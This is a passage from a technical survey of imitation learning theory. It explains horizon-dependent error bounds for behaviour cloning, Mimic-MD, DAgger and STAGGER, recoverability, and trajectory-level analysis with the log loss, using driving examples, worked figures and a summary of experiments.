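The coin tosses remove every regularity that a learner might use, so it can know the right answer only by having seen it. A real driver, by contrast, passes a fallen tree in much the same way as a fallen branch, and does the same at step 12 as at step 13, so a neural network trained on recordings of that driver can often act sensibly at an obstacle it has never seen.

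This matters most when there are many states. A camera can produce so many different images that $|S|H^2/N$ is far larger than $H$ for any realistic number of recordings. The theorem then implies a loss of order $H$ on some problem, but this does not usefully predict the loss for a particular car. *Of Moments and Matching* makes a similar point in favour of its own bounds, which do not depend on the number of states and so apply to continuous problems.

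In the published version, Rajaraman and colleagues note that their bounds are worst-case and do not imply that behaviour cloning beats other algorithms on the more structured problems found in practice. They also think it plausible that algorithms which query the expert do better on those problems. "Optimal" here means only that no other method has a better guarantee across all problems with $|S|$ states.

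A narrower set of problems can have a different universal lower bound. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* studies learners whose recordings contain rounded versions of continuous actions, such as a steering angle to the nearest degree. It proves one lower bound for deterministic experts and another for experts who randomise. Both have the same form as Theorem 6.1, in that for any offline algorithm of the kind the paper considers, there is a hard problem. But the dynamics in those problems must satisfy a stability condition, which limits how far apart two cars can end up when their drivers act slightly differently. Under this condition the unavoidable loss is of order $H$ times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error, so for a given error per step it grows linearly with the horizon.

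## Learners that know the dynamics or can ask the expert

Theorem 6.1 covers offline and interactive learners, but not learners that know the transition probabilities. Engineers can give a learner this knowledge when they have an accurate simulator, as they sometimes do in robotics. The rewards stay hidden from the learner, since a simulator can compute where a car goes without measuring how well it is driven.

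### Mimic-MD

For this setting, Rajaraman and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Mimic-MD in their 2020 paper. (MD stands for minimum distance.) It has four steps:

1. Shuffle the $N$ recordings and split them into two halves, $D_1$ and $D_2$.
2. Consider only policies that copy the expert at every state and step that appears in $D_1$.
3. Find the recordings in $D_2$ that reach unfamiliar territory, meaning a combination of state and step that is missing from $D_1$. From that point on, count how often these recordings are in each state and take each action at each step.
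4. Use the known transitions to calculate the same frequencies for each candidate policy, and choose the policy whose frequencies are closest to the counts.

In symbols, let $g^{\pi}_t(s,a)$ be the chance that a drive under policy $\pi$ has reached unfamiliar territory by step $t$ and takes action $a$ in state $s$ at that step. Let $\hat g_t(s,a)$ be the share of recordings in $D_2$ that do the same. Among the policies that copy $D_1$, Mimic-MD picks the one with the smallest total difference

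$$\sum_{t,s,a}\big|\,g^{\pi}_t(s,a) - \hat g_t(s,a)\,\big|.$$

For example, suppose that each half has 5,000 recordings, and that no recording in $D_1$ passes through a certain junction at step 30 but four in $D_2$ do. By step 60, three of those four are on the main road and one is on the side road. The learner looks for a policy that, after passing through somewhere not covered by $D_1$, is on the main road at step 60 in about 3 of every 5,000 drives and on the side road in about 1.

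The learner can ignore drives that visit only states in $D_1$, because they go exactly as the expert's would and add nothing to the gap. Replacing the counts in the sum above with the expert's true frequencies gives an upper bound on the gap. The counts have to come from $D_2$ because no recording in $D_1$ reaches a state missing from $D_1$.

Behaviour cloning also copies the recordings, but it has no plan for recovering from a wrong choice. A learner that knows the dynamics can work out where each action leads, so if it reaches a state that the expert almost never visits in the recordings, it can choose actions that lead back. Rajaraman and colleagues (2021) describe this as making errors at different steps negatively correlated, since a later action can undo the effect of an earlier one.

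### Where the exponent 3/2 comes from

The expert seldom reaches unfamiliar territory, because $D_1$ would probably contain any state that it visits often. The chance that it has done so by step $t$ is at most of order $|S|t/N$. When the learner uses about $N$ samples to estimate how a total probability of $m$ is divided among $|S|$ states, its error is of order $\sqrt{|S|m/N}$. Setting $m = |S|t/N$ gives an error of order $|S|\sqrt{t}/N$ at step $t$, and adding these up over the episode gives

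$$J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}[J(\hat\pi)] \;\lesssim\; \frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{N}$$

for a deterministic expert, where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor.

A learner could instead match the expert's frequencies everywhere, including in familiar territory. Then $m = 1$ at every step, and the bound is of order $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$. This bound grows linearly with the horizon, but halving it takes four times as many recordings. Ignoring constants, it is worse than behaviour cloning's guarantee once $N$ exceeds $|S|H^2$. Mimic-MD's guarantee is the smaller of $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ and $|S|H^{3/2}/N$.

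With the constants from the 2020 proofs, Mimic-MD has a better guarantee than behaviour cloning only when episodes are longer than 144 steps. Its bound is $\tfrac{16}{3}|S|H^{3/2}/N$, against $\tfrac{4}{9}|S|H^2/N$ for behaviour cloning. With 12 states and 10,000 recordings, the bounds at 100 steps are 6.4 for Mimic-MD and 5.3 for behaviour cloning. At 200 steps, they are 18.1 for Mimic-MD and 21.3 for behaviour cloning.

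In their 2021 paper, Rajaraman and colleagues turned the search for the best policy into a linear program by treating the frequencies themselves as the unknowns. A computer can solve this program in time polynomial in $|S|$, $|A|$ and $H$. The search had looked difficult because the frequencies are polynomials of degree up to $H$ in the policy's action probabilities.

### A lower bound where no action changes the state

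Knowing the dynamics cannot help if actions don't affect which states the learner visits. Rajaraman and colleagues used such a problem to prove a lower bound of order $|S|H/N$ for every learner that knows the dynamics.

This problem has 12 states, and each episode stays in the state where it starts. An episode starts in each of the first 11 states with probability $1/(N+1)$ and otherwise in the twelfth. At each step, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and any other action earns 0. As in the hazard problem, coin tosses decide the expert's action for each state and step.

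If a drive starts in a town that no recording shows, the learner has to guess at every step, and with two actions it loses half of the total reward on average. With 10,000 recordings, the expected gap is about 0.020 over 100 steps and 0.040 over 200. The gap grows linearly with the number of steps because the only risk is that the drive starts in an unrecorded town.

### Three states are enough for $H^{3/2}$

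This left a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{H}$ between the lower bound and Mimic-MD's guarantee. In 2021, Rajaraman and colleagues closed the gap with a problem that has only three states: a main road, a side road and a junction. Every drive starts on the main road. From either road, the car reaches the junction at the next step with probability $1/N$ and otherwise stays on its road. At the junction, one action leads to the main road and the other to the side road. A coin toss decides which action the expert takes there at each step.

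The learner knows all of this except the results of the tosses. For any given step, about 37% of learners have no recording of the junction at that step, so on a 100-step drive the learner doesn't know the expert's choice at about 37 steps. Each unknown choice affects how long the expert spends on the main road.

Suppose that $N = 10{,}000$ and that the learner takes the main road at every junction it has not seen. The expert takes it only about half of the time, so the learner spends about 0.09 more steps per drive on the main road than the expert does. In a 200-step drive the excess is 0.36, four times as much, because all the errors are toward the main road.

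A learner that balances its choices can cancel most of these errors, but not all, because the unknown choices are independent and their effects add up like the steps of a random walk. The remaining uncertainty about the expert's time on the main road has a standard deviation of about 0.017 steps over a 100-step drive and 0.049 over a 200-step drive. Doubling the horizon nearly triples this standard deviation, close to the expected factor of $2^{3/2} \approx 2.8$.

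This uncertainty is harmful because the learner does not know which road earns the reward. If it spends too much time on the main road, it loses reward when the side road is the one that pays, and vice versa. So for every learner there is a version of the problem in which, with at least some constant probability, the gap is at least of order $H^{3/2}/N$. (The theorem requires $N \ge 6H$.)

With two states, Mimic-MD's gap is at most of order $H\log H/N$. If only one of the two states appears in the recordings at some step, the expert is almost certainly in that state, so earlier uncertainty about its position disappears. With three states, the junction can be missing from the recordings while the learner remains unsure how often the expert is on each road.

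Ross and Bagnell's 2010 example also has three states and a choice of road that affects all later rewards. But their expert visits the same states in every episode, so one recording removes all the uncertainty. In the 2021 problem, a junction at any particular step appears in about one recording out of $N$, and learning the expert's choice at one step doesn't help predict its choice at the next. The shortage of data at each step makes this problem hard, and the number of states contributes little to the difficulty.

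### An expert that is known to be optimal

The $H^{3/2}$ lower bound concerns the probability of a large gap, not the average gap. The expert in the junction problem is not optimal, so the learner can do better than the expert on some sets of recordings and worse on others.

Rajaraman and colleagues show the effect of this in a four-state variant, where each drive meets at most one junction. Their learner groups neighbouring steps into blocks and copies the proportions of recorded choices in each block. If three of the four recorded choices in a block were for the main road, it takes the main road with probability 3/4 at every step in that block. Averaged over the recordings, the learner's gap is at most of order $H\log(NH)/N$, which is nearly linear in the horizon.

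If the expert is optimal for the true reward, no learner can beat it, so the gap is never negative. A small average gap therefore means large gaps are rare, so the nearly linear bound holds with probability 0.99. For three-state problems in which only the last step gives a reward, another of their algorithms reduces the gap to order $1/N$, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the horizon. Assuming an optimal expert does not help in this way when the learner does not know the dynamics, because the expert in the example of the road with ten hazards is already optimal.

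They left open whether some learner can achieve an average gap of order $|S|H/N$ on every problem with known dynamics. Their method can match the expert's average frequency at any one state and step to within order $1/N$, but it needs a different policy for each state and step.

### Imperfect simulators and very large state spaces

Simulators are rarely exact, but Rajaraman and colleagues show that Mimic-MD tolerates small errors. Solving its minimisation problem to within $\eta$ adds at most about $\eta$ to the gap, and slightly wrong transition probabilities have the same kind of effect.

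A learner can also gather information about the dynamics by driving, without asking the expert. According to *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), MB-TAIL, an algorithm by Xu and colleagues, needs only such practice drives to reach the optimal rate when there are many recordings. A learner can instead use old driving logs from other sources. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) cites MILO, which learns a model of the dynamics from such extra data and benefits when the data sufficiently cover the expert's behaviour.

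The problem is harder with camera images, because the learner may never see the same state twice. In *On the Value of Interaction*, Rajaraman and colleagues extend Mimic-MD to experts who choose actions using a linear function of $d$ known features. The learner treats a state as familiar if every linear rule that fits the recordings would choose the same action there. For two actions and features spread evenly over a sphere, the chance of meeting an unfamiliar state is of order $d^{3/2}/N$, up to logarithms. This chance grows faster with the number of features than it did with the number of states in the finite case, where it was at most of order $|S|/N$.

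### DAgger

A learner without a simulator may still have access to the expert. DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, uses the expert as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains a first policy on the recordings.
2. The learner drives with its current policy. For each state it reaches, the expert says what it would have done there.
3. The learner adds these examples to all the earlier ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
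4. After repeating steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, the learner keeps the policy that performs best in a validation test.

In the simplest version, the expert takes no actions after the first round and only labels states. Ross and colleagues also allow the expert to take some of the actions in early rounds, when the learner might otherwise visit states that a better policy would never reach.

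In tests on the game Super Tux Kart, extra laps by a human driver did not stop a cloned controller from falling off the track. A controller trained with DAgger stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each, while one trained with the older method SMILe still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., a cloned controller often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its recordings never showed how to get past an obstacle from right beside it.

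### Recoverability

DAgger trains on states that the learner itself reaches, so its guarantee depends on the error at those states. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ be the average probability per step that the learner's action differs from the expert's there. How much each disagreement hurts performance depends on how well the expert could recover from it.

Let $Q^{\pi^*}_t(s,a)$ be the expected reward from step $t$ onwards if the driver takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the expert drives from then on. A problem is $\mu$-recoverable if, for every state $s$, step $t$ and action $a$,

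$$Q^{\pi^*}_t\big(s,\pi^*_t(s)\big) - Q^{\pi^*}_t(s,a) \;\le\; \mu.$$

For example, suppose a wrong turn puts the car on the verge, and the expert needs three steps to get back and earns no reward during them. If no other mistake loses more reward, $\mu = 3$, however long the drive is. If a wrong turn on the first step can put the car in a ditch with no way out, $\mu = H$.

To bound the gap, let $J_t$ be the expected reward when the learner drives for the first $t$ steps and the expert drives for the rest. Then $J_0$ is the expert's value and $J_H$ is the learner's. The drives behind $J_{t-1}$ and $J_t$ differ only in who chooses the action at step $t$, since the learner drives before that step and the expert after it. If the two would choose the same action, there is no difference in reward, and otherwise the difference is at most $\mu$. Hence

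$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;=\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\big(J_{t-1} - J_t\big) \;\le\; \mu\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Pr\big[\hat\pi \text{ and } \pi^* \text{ disagree at step } t\big] \;=\; \mu H\varepsilon_{\text{own}}.$$

Janson's proof of the 2010 theorem used a similar sum with the roles reversed, so the expert chose the actions up to the mistake and the learner chose them afterwards. A learner that never recovers can then lose all the remaining reward after one mistake, even if the expert would have recovered at once.

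With $H = 100$, $\mu = 3$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{own}} = 0.001$, the gap is at most 0.3, and doubling the horizon only doubles this bound. But Ross and Bagnell's policy, which errs on only 0.1% of the expert's steps, errs on 10% of its own because it is always wrong on the side road. If the expert could return from the side road in one step, $\mu$ would be 1 and the bound would be $1 \times 100 \times 0.1 = 10$. The actual gap is 9.9, so recoverability does not reduce this policy's gap.

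Ross and colleagues prove that DAgger finds a policy with a small error on the states it visits, if the class contains one policy that fits all the collected examples well. Their proof treats training as a game in which the learner picks a policy each round and then sees its loss. The learner's method is "no-regret" if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. If the loss is strongly convex and the learner can drive without limit in each round, about $\mu H$ rounds (up to logarithmic factors) are enough for a gap of at most $\mu H\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, where $\varepsilon_N$ is the best fixed policy's average loss.

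### How much interaction helps

This guarantee contains an error rate and does not say how small that rate can be after $N$ episodes. Rajaraman and colleagues answer this in *On the Value of Interaction* for problems with finitely many states and a deterministic expert. Their learner drives one episode with each policy, asks the expert about every state it reaches, and then updates the policy. One episode is enough for an unbiased estimate of the current policy's error on its own states. The final learner picks one of its $N$ policies at random for each drive. Its expected error is at most of order $|S|/N$, which gives a gap of at most order

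$$\frac{\mu|S|H}{N},$$

up to logarithmic factors.

No interactive learner can do much better across all $\mu$-recoverable problems when $N \ge |S|H$. The proof uses the hazard problem with every reward multiplied by $\mu/H$. A mistake then reduces the total reward by at most $\mu$, and the lower bound shrinks from order $|S|H^2/N$ to order $\mu|S|H/N$.

Offline learners do not get the same benefit, because for each one there is a problem with $\mu$ as small as 1 on which its gap is still at least of order $|S|H^2/N$, or of order $H$ if that is smaller. The construction adds a way out of the ditch by making one of at least $H$ possible actions put the car back on the road. The expert would take that action but never enters the ditch, so the recordings do not show which one it is.

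A version with ten hazards and 10,000 episodes shows the size of the difference. It has as many actions as steps, and the same action always gets the car out of the ditch and earns that step's usual reward. An offline learner can try a different action at each step, but on a 100-step drive it would need about 50 tries on average. An interactive learner can drive into the ditch on purpose in its first episode and ask the expert how to get out. It can then spend the other 9,999 episodes following the expert's advice and learning about hazards. It will still meet some hazards it has not seen, but it now loses only one step's reward for each wrong guess.

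| Expected gap | $H = 100$ | $H = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Offline learner | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Interactive learner | 0.036 | 0.073 |

The offline learner's gap quadruples when the horizon doubles, while the interactive learner's only doubles.

The large number of actions matters in this construction. With two actions, an offline learner could soon get out of the ditch by choosing at random, as on the side road with policies A and B. Offline learners would also do well if the car rolled out by itself. In both cases $\mu$ is small, but a learner can recover without the expert. Interaction helps most when the expert knows how to recover and the learner cannot easily work it out.

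### Why this does not contradict Theorem 6.1

In the hard problem behind Theorem 6.1, $\mu = H$, so the guarantee $\mu|S|H/N$ becomes $|S|H^2/N$, which agrees with the theorem. Assuming a smaller $\mu$ excludes that problem, so the lower bound for interactive learners no longer applies.

*Learning Equilibria from Data* likewise credits Foster and colleagues with proving that interaction cannot beat behaviour cloning in the worst case without further assumptions. Recoverability is one such assumption.

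More recent work has found another, which concerns what the learner's model can represent. Viano and colleagues study learners that can represent the expert's value function (the expected reward when the expert is in charge) but perhaps not the expert's policy. Their interactive algorithm, OVI, needs only this assumption to be efficient in both data and computation. They also prove that, under this assumption alone, the data any offline algorithm needs must grow with the complexity of the class of possible expert policies. In their experiments, OVI outperformed behaviour cloning, DAgger and offline methods based on value functions, by the largest margin when the learner's network was much less expressive than the expert's.

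## One rule shared across all steps

The quadratic lower bound of Rajaraman and colleagues requires an expert whose correct action at each hazard changes unpredictably from step to step. Foster and colleagues studied learners that use one rule, or one set of network weights, at every step. They worked out how the loss grows with the horizon for these learners, assuming that the learner's class of rules includes the expert's.

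### Two tight bounds with a loose product

The usual guarantee for behaviour cloning combines two inequalities. If a policy from a finite class $\Pi$ fits $N$ recordings, its supervised error $\varepsilon$ is at most of order $\log|\Pi|/N$. Ross and Bagnell's theorem then bounds the gap by $H^2\varepsilon$, which is at most of order $H^2\log|\Pi|/N$. Foster and colleagues note that each inequality is tight on some problem. The combined bound would be tight only if both were tight on the same problem.

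Two policies for a 100-step drive show why they are not.

- On 1% of drives there is fog from start to finish, and the policy picks the wrong action at every foggy step. Its supervised error is 0.01, so $H^2\varepsilon = 100$. But it drives perfectly on the other 99% of drives, so its gap is at most 1.
- On the 1% of drives that start at the car park from the earlier example, the policy makes one wrong choice and forfeits all the reward. Its supervised error is only 0.0001, so $H^2\varepsilon = 1$, and its gap is about 1.

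Both policies go wrong on one drive in 100, so recordings are equally likely to reveal either policy's mistakes. After 100 recordings, each policy has a 37% chance of remaining undetected. To reach a gap of 100, a policy would have to make as many errors as the one in fog and lose a whole drive with each error, which is impossible because a drive can be lost only once.

In the fog example, longer recordings don't reduce $\varepsilon$, even though they contain more decisions. A drive is either foggy throughout or not at all, so the learner finds out no more about the expert's rule for fog from 100 foggy steps than from one.

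### Counting drives instead of steps

Foster and colleagues therefore measure error over whole trajectories. For an expert who never randomises, the trajectory-level error is

$$\rho(\hat\pi) = \Pr\big[\hat\pi \text{ and } \pi^* \text{ disagree at some step of the episode}\big].$$

A drive with one disagreement and a drive with 100 each count once toward $\rho$. Since a drive with no disagreement earns exactly what the expert would, the gap is at most $H\rho$, or $R\rho$ if the total reward per episode is at most $R$.

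The trajectory-level error $\rho$ is the same whether the expert or the learner is driving, because with the same wind and bumps the two drives are identical until the first disagreement. The error per step can differ, and for Ross and Bagnell's constructed policy it is 0.001 on the expert's steps and 0.1 on the policy's own. The policy's $\rho$ is 0.1 in both cases, and multiplying it by the 99 units of reward at stake gives the policy's exact gap of 9.9.

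We can now bound $\rho$ in a few lines. Suppose every policy in $\Pi$ is deterministic, $\Pi$ contains the expert, and the learner picks any policy that matches every recorded action.

1. A policy with trajectory-level error $\rho$ matches one recording with probability $1-\rho$. It matches all $N$ with probability $(1-\rho)^N \le e^{-\rho N}$.
2. There are at most $|\Pi|$ policies whose error exceeds some threshold $\rho_0$. The chance that *any* of them survives all the recordings is at most $|\Pi|e^{-\rho_0 N}$.
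3. This chance equals $\delta$ when $\rho_0 = \log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, every surviving policy satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; H\rho(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{H\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

If $\log|\Pi|$ does not depend on the horizon $H$, the bound is linear in $H$. If the total reward is also at most 1, as in a task with a single reward for a correct final answer, the bound does not depend on $H$.

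In *On the Value of Interaction*, Rajaraman and colleagues had already found linear growth for classes of experts who use the same linear rule at every step. Their learner minimises the share of recordings in which it ever disagrees with the expert. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this result and extend it to arbitrary classes, with a training method that engineers already use.

### Does the gain come from the loss function?

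That method is behaviour cloning with the log loss, which chooses the policy with the smallest value of

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\hat\pi_t(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)},$$

where $s^i_t$ and $a^i_t$ are the state and the expert's action at step $t$ of recording $i$. Minimising it is the same as maximising likelihood. The older analysis used a counting loss, the share of recorded steps at which the policy disagrees with the expert. Foster and colleagues write that this "seemingly small change" in the loss has significant benefits.

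For the case just proved, the choice between the log loss and the counting loss makes no difference. A policy that never randomises has a log loss of zero if it matches every recorded action and an infinite one otherwise. Its counting loss is also zero only if it matches every action. Both losses therefore leave the same policies to choose from, and the improvement comes entirely from counting drives. Foster and colleagues prove this near the end of their paper and call the comparison "a subtle point". The result also qualifies their earlier remark that the quadratic guarantee is tight for behaviour cloning with the counting loss. When the class contains a deterministic expert and training fits the recordings exactly, that guarantee is too large by a factor of $H$.

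They give imperfect training as one reason to prefer the log loss. If training stops short of the best fit by $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$, the extra gap can be of order $H^2\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ under the counting loss, but only $H\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ under the log loss. Much of this difference arises because they average the counting loss over steps but sum the log loss over a whole recording. Over a 100-step recording, Ross and Bagnell's constructed policy has an expected 0.1 disagreements and a log loss of $\log(1/0.9) \approx 0.105$, or 0.001 and 0.00105 per step. Training that stops once the average loss per step falls below 0.0011 could therefore produce this policy under either loss.

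The log loss has a clearer advantage when the expert randomises. If the expert takes the main road 60% of the time, the counting loss favours a policy that always takes it, whereas the log loss favours one that takes it 60% of the time. The trajectory-level error also breaks down here, because two independent runs of the same randomising policy disagree with each other. Foster and colleagues use the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions instead. When the expert is deterministic, this distance always lies between $\rho/4$ and $2\rho$. For the constructed policy it is 0.103, and $\rho$ is 0.1. Their general guarantee for a deterministic expert, which also covers classes with randomising policies, is

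$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

Assuming a finite class keeps the proof short, but similar results hold for some infinite classes. For a model that learns only the weights on $d$ fixed features, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* gives a polynomial-time training method that reduces the squared distance to order $d/N$, up to logarithmic factors, when the class contains the expert.

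### Where the other factor of $H$ went

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that every offline learner has a loss of at least order $|S|H^2/N$ on some problem. The new bound is consistent with this because $\log|\Pi|$ can grow with the horizon. With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, there are $|A|^{|S|}$ deterministic policies that use one rule for all steps, and $|A|^{|S|H}$ that use a separate rule for each step. The logarithm is $|S|\log|A|$ in the first case and $H|S|\log|A|$ in the second, where the extra factor of $H$ makes the new bound grow as $H^2$.

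For 50 positions, three actions and 100,000 recordings, the simple proof gives these limits on the gap, each with 95% confidence:

| | $H = 100$ | $H = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| One rule for all steps | 0.058 | 0.116 |
| A separate rule for each step | 5.5 | 22 |

The road with ten hazards shows the same effect from the learner's side. With 10,000 recordings and a separate coin for each step, the smallest possible average gap was 0.92 over 100 steps and 3.65 over 200. If one coin per hazard instead fixes the expert's action for the whole drive, each hazard appears about 100 times somewhere in the recordings of 100-step drives, so the learner almost certainly knows them all. Each hazard would have to be about $H$ times rarer to make the problem hard again. The average gap would then be only about 0.009 over 100 steps and 0.018 over 200, which is linear growth.

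Sharing a rule also reduces DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning. With separate rules, Foster and colleagues' guarantee for a log-loss version of DAgger is better than the one for behaviour cloning by a factor of about $H/\mu$. With a shared rule, the DAgger guarantee is of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/N$ and the behaviour cloning guarantee is of order $H\log|\Pi|/N$, so asking the expert improves the guarantee only if $\mu$ is well below 1.

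*Learning When to Stop* applies the same idea to a learner whose roads change after training. The learner has recordings of the expert's states and actions on the old roads, but only the states on the new ones. It drives with one policy that fits the recordings, and stops the first time any of a small set of other policies that also fit would act differently. Checking each step separately would take a number of recordings proportional to $H^2$, even with the total cost of an episode held fixed. Checking whole stretches of driving removes that factor, and the number needed for an error of $\eta$ is of order $\log|\Pi|/\eta^2$, up to logarithms. Here too, the number still depends on the horizon through $\log|\Pi|$ if the policies do not share weights across steps.

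### A linear loss that no learner avoids

Foster and colleagues also prove that linear growth is the best possible guarantee, using a problem with two states and two candidate experts. In a driving version of the problem, the weather is either clear or foggy for the whole drive, whatever the driver does. The candidates act identically in clear weather, where there is no reward. In fog, one always keeps left and the other always keeps right, and each step on the true expert's side earns a reward of 1.

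A learner that has never seen the expert in fog has to guess which side to take. With 99 recordings and a 1% chance of fog, the arithmetic is the same as for the car park, and the expected gap is again 0.18 for 100 steps and 0.37 for 200. If fog becomes rarer as $N$ grows, the gap stays of order $H/N$. This lower bound is universal. It holds even if the learner knows the dynamics, the expert is optimal and uses the same rule at every step, and a wrong action loses only one step's reward. The learner lacks only one binary fact, which is the side the expert takes in fog. An interactive learner does no better, because it cannot make fog appear.

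A variant even lets the learner drive any number of times and counts only the drives on which it asks the expert something. There are $m$ equally likely starting towns. The expert keeps left either in all of them or in all but one, where it keeps right. A learner that asks on fewer than some constant fraction of $m$ drives will probably not have asked in the town where the expert keeps right, and its worst-case gap is of order $H/m$.

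*Learning Equilibria from Data* calls it surprising that interaction has no worst-case advantage, given that earlier results favoured DAgger and similar methods. But those results bound the loss for a given error rate, not for a given number of recordings.

Interaction can still be very useful on particular problems. Suppose that in clear weather the driver can turn off onto a practice track, where the expert would act exactly as in fog. A learner that goes there and asks the expert what to do can identify the expert after a few drives. Offline learners get no data from the track, because the expert doesn't use it. DAgger never reaches it either, because it only mixes policies from a class in which no policy turns off.

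Another of Foster and colleagues' examples has only two steps. The expert first presses a button chosen at random from a hidden half of $M$ buttons. If the learner presses a wrong one, a single action at the second step repairs the mistake. An offline learner that must output a policy from the class needs on the order of $M$ recordings to learn the buttons. DAgger can learn just the repair, which takes only a handful of drives. Because the horizon is two, this advantage doesn't come from long episodes.

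### Counting labels instead of drives

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, accept the lower bound but question how expert effort is measured, since labeling all 100 states of a drive is more work than labeling one. Their algorithm, STAGGER, runs its current policy for one episode, picks one state from it at random, has the expert label only that state, and updates the policy.

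With $M$ labels, STAGGER's gap is at most of order $\mu H\log|\Pi|/M$. Behaviour cloning gets only $M/H$ full recordings from the same number of labels, which gives it a guarantee of order $H^2\log|\Pi|/M$. STAGGER's guarantee is therefore better as long as an interactive label costs less than about $H/\mu$ times as much as a recorded one, which is about 33 times for $H = 100$ and $\mu = 3$.

This does not conflict with the lower bound, as the fog example shows. The weather never changes during a drive, so one label from a foggy drive is as informative as 100. STAGGER needs as many drives as before but only a hundredth of the labels.

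Li and Zhang compared the two methods on four simulated control tasks with 1,000-step episodes, running each ten times. With half as many labels, STAGGER matched or beat behaviour cloning on several tasks, though its advantage was smaller on Ant and Hopper. They treated recorded and interactive labels as requiring equal effort, which favours STAGGER if experts find it harder to label isolated states than to perform the task.

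### Randomising experts bring the square back

When the expert randomises, sharing one rule across all steps is not enough to ensure that the number of recordings needed grows only linearly with the length of the drive. Suppose each drive has one fork at the start, the expert takes the main road about half the time, and the car then stays on the road it took. After 10,000 recordings, the observed share of main-road drives typically differs from the true share by 0.005. A learner that copies the observed share spends too much or too little time on the main road, by an average of about 0.5 steps per 100-step drive. For 200-step drives the discrepancy is 1.0 steps, and reducing it to 0.5 takes 40,000 recordings, four times as many.

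Foster and colleagues turn this into a lower bound for every learner, offline or interactive. The problem has three states, two actions and two candidate experts, who favour different roads very slightly. Either road may be the one that pays. For each algorithm there is a version of the problem on which, with probability at least 1/8, the gap is at least of order

$$\frac{H}{\sqrt N}.$$

A learner therefore needs on the order of $H^2$ trajectories to keep the gap below a fixed amount, even though the class has only two members and each applies the same rule at every fork.

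The growth is slower if each choice matters less. With a fork every ten steps, the 10,000 recordings of a 100-step drive contain 100,000 choices, and the typical discrepancy falls to 0.16 steps. Over 200 steps it is 0.22, so doubling the horizon requires only twice as many recordings to keep the discrepancy the same. The general bound depends on a variance $\sigma^2$, which measures how much the expert's random choices affect its expected reward, summed over the episode. For behaviour cloning with the log loss, the gap is at most of order $\sqrt{\sigma^2\log|\Pi|/N}$, plus a term that shrinks almost as fast as $1/N$. The variance is zero for a deterministic expert and can reach $H^2$ when one choice decides the reward for the whole episode.

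Rajaraman and colleagues' guarantee for randomising experts shrinks almost as fast as $1/N$, but it is an average over all possible sets of recordings. The new bound concerns a single learner. Foster and colleagues believe that the fast average rate is an artefact of having few states and actions, and *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) repeats this view.

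### Experiments with longer episodes

To test whether the horizon matters in practice, Foster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate other neural networks on four tasks. Each student started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, so the class was certain to contain the expert's network. They varied the number of recordings and the horizon, which ran from 50 to 500 steps on the first two tasks. They also scaled the rewards so that the expert's average score was at most 1.

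| Task | What the learner does | Effect of a longer horizon on the scaled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | moves the joints of a simulated walking figure | little or none |
| BeamRider | plays an Atari game from screen images | slight fall |
| Car | changes lanes to avoid obstacles and reach a goal | slight rise |
| Dyck | closes a string of open brackets in the right order | clear rise |

Because of the scaling, a flat line means the loss in unscaled reward grows in proportion to $H$. Quadratic growth would have appeared as a tenfold rise between 50 and 500 steps, and neither Walker2d nor BeamRider showed a rise close to that.

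This result agrees with the theory but tests it only weakly, since the theory only limits how large the gap can be. Even under the old analysis, an environment where mistakes are easy to correct could produce a flat line. Foster and colleagues similarly suspect that longer episodes helped in BeamRider by providing more data per recording.

#### Why the bracket task got harder

In the Dyck task, a small transformer received the beginning of a string with three kinds of bracket and had to complete it with exactly $H$ more symbols. It scored 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The transformer used the same weights at every step, but for a fixed number of recordings, the gap still grew with $H$.

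Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert. Longer strings are harder to complete, so the class has to be richer to contain a network that can complete them, and $\log|\Pi|$ grows even though the weights are shared. In Walker2d and BeamRider, by contrast, they used the same expert for every horizon. They measured complexity roughly, by the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. This measure rose with $H$ on the bracket task and much less on Car, in line with the gaps. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation across two tasks, with an indirect measure of complexity.

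#### Losses and distances

Students trained with squared error, the loss that Pomerleau used, did about as well on Walker2d and Car as those trained with the log loss. This fits the view that most of the theoretical gain comes from the analysis. On BeamRider, the squared-error student did not improve even with 500 recordings, possibly because of numerical problems in training.

One Walker2d experiment, with 500 recordings of 500 steps, compared several predictors of a student's score during training. Some students had nearly the same squared error on held-out recordings but very different scores. An estimate of the Hellinger distance between whole trajectories predicted the scores better. This result is the practical counterpart of the difference between $\varepsilon$ and $\rho$.

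#### How far the guarantee reaches

These experiments leave out the misspecified case by design. The guarantee is also far too weak to predict the actual scores. The students learned to walk from a few hundred recordings, but the simple proof guarantees nothing until the number of recordings exceeds $\log|\Pi|$. That is about 110,000 for 5,000 weights stored in 32 bits each, and the Walker2d network has more than 5,000 weights.

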